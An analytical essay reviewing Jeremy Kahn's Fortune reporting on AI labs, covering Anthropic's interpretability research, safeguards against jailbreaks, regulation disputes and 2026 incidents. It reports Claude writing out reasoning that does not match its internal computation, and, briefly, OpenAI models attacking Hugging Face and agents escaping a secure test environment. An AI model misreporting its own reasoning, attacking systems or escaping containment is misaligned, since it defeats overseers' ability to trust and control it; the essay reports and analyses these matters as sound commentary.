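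These speakers differ over who should decide what is safe. Leahy wanted elected governments to decide, while Altman and Brockman described a process that OpenAI would run itself. Wolf trusted a large community of developers and wanted to counter concentrated power by releasing models openly. In the same issue of the newsletter, Kahn described a contrasting proposal from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected AGI before 2030, most likely in 2027, and wanted the US government to help secure the leading labs and to fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In Kahn's account, Wolf gave no date for dangerous systems, but his position depends on one, because researchers may need years to make open models safe and AGI could arrive first.

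### Rohit Prasad and the questions Kahn did not ask

On 9 December 2024, Kahn interviewed Rohit Prasad, Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence, at Brainstorm AI in San Francisco. Kahn asked about Amazon's new models and their training data, the delayed update to Alexa, relations with Anthropic, the competition for engineers and how businesses could earn a return on AI. The one audience question was about Jeff Bezos. Neither man mentions safety, misuse or regulation in the transcript of Fortune's video of the session.

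Prasad's answer on the pace of progress bears on risk. Kahn asked about the then-common suspicion that large language models were hitting a wall. Prasad replied that whenever AI comes close to a wall, "there's a new invention". Developers had first improved models by training them to predict text, and then by training them on many different tasks. Now, he said, they were getting gains from inference, the computing a model does while it answers. He was right that progress would continue. But he gave no date for AGI, and Kahn didn't ask what Amazon would do if one of its models became dangerous.

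Prasad said the field was moving towards agents that do things for people, such as calling an Uber or making a reservation, and called Alexa a "super agent". This gave Kahn a clear opening to ask about a risk Amodei had described to him on stage in July 2023, that systems able to act on the internet might one day become hard to stop. Kahn asked only whether Amazon was moving towards such agents, then invited questions from the audience.

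Kahn came closest to challenging Prasad over harm when he asked about electricity. Prasad said Amazon's newest chip gave 40% better performance for its price than the one before, and that the company used as much renewable energy as it could. Kahn objected that when models become more efficient, people may use them more, so total consumption rises. He asked whether Amazon was seeing this effect, known as the Jevons paradox. Prasad talked about making each request cheaper and said every application in the world would come to use inference. That seems like a reason to expect consumption to rise, but he didn't say whether it would.

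Kahn was still interested in AI safety. Eight days after the session, he published a newsletter whose headline, in Fortune's list of his articles, begins "Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe". He probably chose his questions to suit a short session and an audience of executives.

### What Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude

One problem with Wolf's appeal to many eyes is that looking at a model's weights reveals little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn more by working out which parts of a model do what. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (27 March 2025), Kahn reported on a new method from Anthropic and interviewed Josh Batson, one of the researchers.

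Earlier researchers had studied single neurons or small groups of them, or removed pieces of a model to see how its performance changed. Anthropic's team trained a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to represent the workings of the first in terms of features that people can interpret. One feature might stand for every conjugation of a verb, and another for any phrase that means "more than". The researchers could then trace which features tend to work together as a circuit, and follow a piece of reasoning from one layer of the model to the next. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude, and reported several findings:

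- When Claude writes a rhyming poem, it picks the rhyming words first and then builds lines that end with them. It therefore plans ahead, although its basic training is to predict the next word.
- Claude has no wholly separate machinery for each language. It uses the same features for a concept that several languages share, then puts the result into the language of the conversation.
- The reasoning Claude writes out is sometimes invented. The researchers showed this by giving it a hard maths problem with a wrong hint. On easier questions, it claimed to have done a calculation for which, Batson said, the team's techniques "reveal no evidence at all".

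The last finding matters most for safety. If a model's written reasoning were always a true record, people could check it for bad intentions. Kahn described Claude as "lying" to please the user, which goes further than the evidence. The researchers found a mismatch between what the model wrote and what they could trace inside it, but they didn't establish that the model meant to deceive anyone.

In its own account of the work, Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that the tools may introduce features of their own. The model could therefore have done a calculation in the part the researchers didn't see. This seems unlikely to explain every case, but it makes the finding of "no evidence" weaker than it sounds.

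Anthropic told Kahn about other limits. The method doesn't capture attention, the process by which a model weights each part of a prompt as it composes an answer. An expert also needed several hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the company didn't know how to extend the technique to much longer prompts. That is a serious problem for using it in supervision, since the written reasoning of newer models runs to thousands of words.

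Kahn reported these weaknesses, but Batson is the only researcher he quoted, and no scientist outside Anthropic assessed the work. Kahn himself answered the objection that people's minds are opaque too and we rely on people anyway. He argued that humans make familiar kinds of mistakes, while a language model works so differently that it can fail in ways a person almost never would.

Batson said that in "another year or two" researchers would know more about how these models think than about how people think, "because we can just do all the experiments we want." That is a good reason for optimism, since a scientist can copy a model, change one part and run it again thousands of times, which nobody can do with a brain. The two years end in March 2027, and there is no agreed way to measure whether the prediction has come true. The prediction is also modest, because people understand so little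 about their own thinking. A lab that wants to rule out deception in a powerful model needs to understand it far better than that, and nobody has yet produced a complete account of how any large model works.

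## The Anthropic profile of December 2025 and the interviews of 2026

In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, the cover story of Fortune's December 2025/January 2026 issue, Kahn (2025) argued that Anthropic's safety work was helping it win over big business. By the time the story appeared online on 2 December, big companies were asking many of the same questions about AI models as Anthropic's safety researchers, such as whether a model follows instructions and how easily someone can trick it into misbehaving. Kahn made this overlap his theme. He had exclusive access to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and also interviewed other executives and several customers.

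Anthropic had grown from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300. Investors valued it at $183 billion, and it expected to finish 2025 earning revenue at a rate of nearly $10 billion a year.

### Does safety sell?

Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety research and sales. The clearest example is resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A model that resists them is less likely to explain how to make a biological weapon, and also to reveal a company's secrets or produce hate speech under its name. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers simply want to know whether the model does what they asked.

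Amodei also thought that selling to businesses gives a lab better incentives. Consumer companies tend to depend on advertising, he said, so they gain from making products addictive. He gave "AI slop" and "AI girlfriends" as examples. He didn't mention OpenAI, but Kahn noted that it had moved towards both.

Kahn gave three comparisons of the business market, some of them in *How Anthropic’s safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025), the newsletter that accompanied the profile:

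| Source | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures survey | Share of use by businesses | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| HSBC estimates | Share of spending | 40% | 29% | 22% |
| Data the companies gave investors | Revenue from selling access to models through an API | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion | not given |

OpenAI objected to the first of these because Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic and used a small sample. OpenAI also said it had a million paying business customers to Anthropic's 330,000. But the HSBC estimates support Menlo's, and the revenue figures came from the two companies themselves. OpenAI may simply have had many more small customers. Anthropic was probably ahead among businesses that build products on these models.

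That doesn't show that safety was the reason. The best evidence that it was came from Nick Johnston of Salesforce, who said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Kahn added that independent safety benchmarks support this, but he didn't name any. The other customers he quoted had different reasons. Figma, which makes design software, liked the code Claude wrote, IBM liked its grasp of old programming languages, and Novo Nordisk had cut the time it took to compile clinical trial reports from at least twelve weeks to minutes. Kahn wrote that Claude was winning customers "largely because it performs better than rivals" at the tasks they care about. In the newsletter he called safety "part of the answer", which is about as much as his evidence supports.

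Using the single word "safety" for all this work is also a problem, because Anthropic's customers benefit from some of it much more than the rest. A customer notices when Claude invents a fact or leaks a document, and can switch to a competitor. It gains little when Claude refuses to help a stranger make a virus, or when Anthropic studies whether a future model might escape control. Businesses therefore reward reliability and some protection against misuse, but have much less reason to pay for work on existential risk.

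Anthropic's own staff were cautious even about reliability. The newsletter carried an early look at a company study of 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude for about 60% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, because they still had to check the results. Kahn asked whether this contradicted Amodei's forecast from March 2025 that AI would write 90% of companies' code by the end of the year. A spokesperson replied that the sample was small and that the study had no separate category for writing code. The answer is fair, because a model can draft most of the code while people review all of it. Kahn reported that Anthropic worked roughly this way, which means that much of the reliability came from the reviewers.

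Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, said in the profile that Anthropic would make specialised products only if they helped solve a general problem of intelligence or created "a flywheel effect" that sped up progress towards superhuman AI. He thought Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had this effect because models could write the code for future models. Kahn reported the remark as product strategy and didn't discuss it as a risk. It looks more important now, because a year later Amodei was asking for legal limits on the full form of this process.

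### The safeguards Dave Orr described

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told Kahn what the company does in addition to constitutional AI:

- It filters Claude's training data, removing material such as scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses.
- Separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, screen users' prompts for jailbreak attempts and check that Claude's answers comply with its constitution.
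- Red-teamers, people who attack the system on purpose, look for weaknesses that Orr's teams then try to fix.
- A threat intelligence group investigates users whose prompts look suspicious. It found Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies.

These measures partly make up for one another's failures. Filtering still helps after a successful jailbreak, because a model can't easily repeat what it never learned, although a user could paste a filtered-out paper into the conversation. The classifiers force an attacker to get past more than one model. The threat intelligence group often finds people only once they are already using Claude for a crime, as in both of Kahn's examples. The profile has no figures on how often any of the safeguards fail.

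Orr's list is almost entirely about misuse. Red-teamers can also look for signs that a model is pursuing its own aims, but filtering virology papers doesn't address that problem.

### David Sacks and the California law

In the week Kahn met Amodei, Anthropic was dealing with a series of hostile posts from David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar. Jack Clark, the Anthropic cofounder who heads its policy work, had told a conference that AI models were like mysterious and sometimes scary creatures. Sacks accused Clark and the company of attempting regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to favour itself over its competitors. According to this accusation, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to win public support for rules that it is better placed than anyone to follow.

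The White House was also unhappy that Anthropic had endorsed California's new law, which requires labs that build powerful models to disclose how they are trying to avert catastrophic risks. The administration wanted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Clark told Kahn that Anthropic would rather have federal rules, but that the technology "isn't sitting around waiting for a federal bill". He said California had developed its law carefully and in consultation with industry.

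The content of the law is a better defence than consultation with industry, which is weak because a company would also use it to capture a law. Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alike, and a rule aimed at labs with powerful models does little to keep small companies out of the market. Amodei's public response was more conciliatory. In a blog post that many people took as a reply to Sacks, he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI would bring both benefits and harms, and that policy should maximise the benefits and minimise the harms.

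Sacks and other critics thought that requiring safety tests would slow the adoption of AI. Kahn himself argued in the newsletter that safety had made companies more willing to adopt Claude. This answers only part of the objection, because a company can drop voluntary tests that cost too much, but not tests the law requires. Someone who accepted Kahn's evidence could also conclude that the market already rewards safety and that a law is unnecessary. The case for a law is stronger for dangers that customers don't pay a lab to prevent.

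Clark was right not to wait for Congress. Ten months later, Fortune reported that the biggest AI companies had gone to the White House and promised to police themselves. By then Sacks had changed his complaint from regulatory capture to slow bureaucracy. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune published Kahn's response under a headline about how plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Regulatory capture would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals, but a slow bureaucracy would hold up Anthropic too.

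### Jensen Huang and chip exports to China

Amodei wanted the United States to limit exports of AI chips to China, which put him in conflict with Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei compared the race for powerful AI to the Manhattan Project. He said people should worry about an authoritarian government getting powerful AI, and about it being ahead, just as they worry about one getting nuclear weapons.

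Huang's best-known criticism, that he "disagrees with pretty much everything" Amodei says, was about jobs, although the profile presents it as following directly from this dispute. Nolan (2025) reported the remark in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees* in June 2025, when Huang was at the VivaTech trade show in Paris. Amodei had suggested that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment up to 20%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang also said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should.

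Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. He later called it an "outrageous lie" on the Big Technology podcast, Wccftech reported. He was much more polite with Kahn, saying that he had great respect for Huang and that Anthropic always wanted to work with Nvidia. Amodei's denial is convincing, since the rules he has proposed would bind Anthropic too. But both men had money at stake in the argument over chips. Export limits reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Chinese labs that, as Kahn noted, were giving away powerful coding models.

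Amodei's objection to authoritarian governments also had limits. The profile mentions a message to employees, published by Wired, in which he explained why he was reluctantly seeking money from Persian Gulf states. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever profit from our success". An investor doesn't necessarily gain control over the technology, so the two positions are compatible, but the profile doesn't say whether Kahn asked him about it.

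### "Doomer"

Amodei told Kahn he wasn't a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He had been angrier about the word that summer, when Fortune (2025) reported that he connected his hurry to develop beneficial AI with his father's death. He told Kahn that AGI would help cure many diseases, that he wanted the cures as soon as possible, and that economic growth would rise a lot "if we get this right".

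Kahn reported that Amodei still worried about models making it easier to engineer a biological weapon and about AI displacing workers on a large scale, and was still convinced that AGI and then superintelligence were coming. The profile doesn't mention the danger he had described to Kahn on stage in 2023, that models could become too autonomous to stop. It also leaves out his estimate of the probability of disaster, which he had publicly put at 25% that September. Someone who thinks things will probably go well can reasonably reject the label, but 25% is an extraordinary risk, and readers of the profile would not have guessed that his estimate was so high.

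Anthropic's later message to investors was starker. In September 2026, Fortune listed "a fear that AI could end humanity" among the contents of the company's leaked prospectus. Companies list possible disasters in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't a confession, but few companies would think of including this risk.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. Amodei told Kahn that he had "lots of friends in the Trump administration" but that "when we disagree, we're gonna say so." He acknowledged that agreeing with everything officials wanted could be good for business.

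In late February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from government work because of a disagreement over its military uses. On 28 February Kahn reported in Fortune that the government had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Sam Altman defended the deal but admitted that the "optics don't look good".

Amodei's promise to Kahn therefore held up well. Anthropic kept to its position even after the Pentagon had threatened it, which carried more risk than disagreeing in a blog post. Kahn called the designation unprecedented and thought it would probably slow the company's growth, but there is little sign that it did. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?* that by April Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had secured more from Google. By September it was heading for a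 stock market listing at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

Anthropic was less firm about its own rules. On the day of the Pentagon's threat, it said it would soften the central commitment of its safety framework. According to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), the company reasoned that one lab can't keep its pledges when its rivals have no such constraints.

This counts against the argument of Kahn's profile. If customers rewarded every kind of safety, a stricter pledge would have been an advantage over OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic evidently thought this one was a handicap. Its reasoning is also a good argument for binding rules, because a law would put the same constraint on its competitors. Sacks could call a request for such a law regulatory capture, but a company that sincerely wanted to be careful without falling behind would ask for it too.

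Anthropic's relations with the government worsened again in June, when the administration restricted two of its models, Fable and Mythos. On 16 June Kahn argued in Fortune's *Eye on AI* that the United States now had a licensing regime for the most capable models and didn't want to admit it. Fable was available again by 2 July, but Kahn thought US policy was "still a mess". A week later he and Emily Forlini reported that, according to a British agency, OpenAI's latest model probably had cyber vulnerabilities similar to the one that had led to export controls on Fable. Because an unacknowledged licensing regime has no public standard, outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies alike.

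### The revenue forecast

At the end of the profile, Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, a period that ended on 2 December 2026. Anthropic had told investors in August 2025 that it could take in as much as $26 billion in 2026. The strained capacity and the planned listing are both consistent with rapid growth, but they don't show whether Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

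A proper comparison needs figures from both companies, calculated in the same way. Anthropic has had to prepare a prospectus, but Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so it hasn't had to publish equivalent accounts. Amodei also didn't specify whether he meant revenue for the latest month or for the whole year, and a faster-growing company can pass its rival on the monthly figure well before the yearly one.

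The leaked prospectus also showed steep losses. Amodei had joked to Kahn about rivals "setting cash on fire", but the profile reported that Anthropic was losing money too and didn't expect to break even until 2028.

### Kahn's reporting and commentary in 2026

Kahn wrote extensively about risk and regulation in 2026, mostly in news and commentary. Fortune's lists of his articles for much of the year include no headline announcing an interview with the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In January he reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) covered a public disagreement among leading figures in the field. In another report from Davos, Kahn wrote that chief executives expected AI to take jobs more slowly than Amodei did, so Huang was not alone in his original objection.

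Kahn's closest thing to an interview about regulation was a January exclusive on Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who had founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that calls for independent safety audits of the top labs. Part of the idea soon gained support. In September Amodei said that Anthropic would have outside evaluators permanently in its offices to review its safety work, and named the nonprofit METR as his preferred partner. That gives outsiders far more access than they had before. But a lab that chooses its own evaluator can later replace it, which an audit required by law could prevent.

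Kahn's conference coverage was mostly about money. His June newsletter from Brainstorm Tech was about how hard it is to earn a return on AI, and his October newsletter from the Fortune AIQ Summit was about how large companies can get value from it. His vodcast, Fortune AI Weekly, is commentary unless a guest from a lab joins the hosts.

In July he and Forlini reported OpenAI's admission that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. They called the incident a "warning shot" for regulation. The day before, Kahn had examined a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a "FINRA for AI", and asked in his headline whether the idea was any good. FINRA is the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, so a version for AI would probably give the labs a larger role in their own supervision than a government agency would. In late September Kahn reported that OpenAI's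 agents had again escaped a secure test environment and the company was pausing training for a second time.

In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, his commentary of 15 September, Kahn (2026) described a change in public opinion. He wrote that existential risk had never captured the public's imagination as climate change or nuclear war had, and that politicians who discussed AI had talked about jobs, utility bills and civil liberties. Then Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned with a warning that went viral. Kahn thought it had more effect than earlier warnings from better-known people because the Hugging Face incident and people's own experience with AI agents had made loss of control easier to imagine. This explanation is plausible, though he also pointed to the timing, just before Anthropic's planned listing.

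According to the same commentary, Altman had told Shontell a few days earlier that he favoured an industry-wide slowdown and would have no trouble telling investors that safety had cost them money. He also hinted that talks with rivals had begun. Amodei then called for a slowdown among labs in democratic countries and said that some forms of cooperation would need an exemption from antitrust law. His older argument about chips is relevant because, if labs in democracies slow down, export limits are one of the few ways to stop Chinese labs from using the time to catch up.

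Kahn's November feature on the singularity also opens with lab leaders, but it quotes remarks they made elsewhere. Hassabis told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and Clark said in a speech to the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026. The company that spoke to Fortune was Stripe, a payments processor, which described a surge in new businesses. Clark used the word "singularity" to mean the point at which AI speeds up science beyond what people can easily follow. If he is right that this has started, lawmakers have even less time than he suggested to Kahn when he defended the California law.
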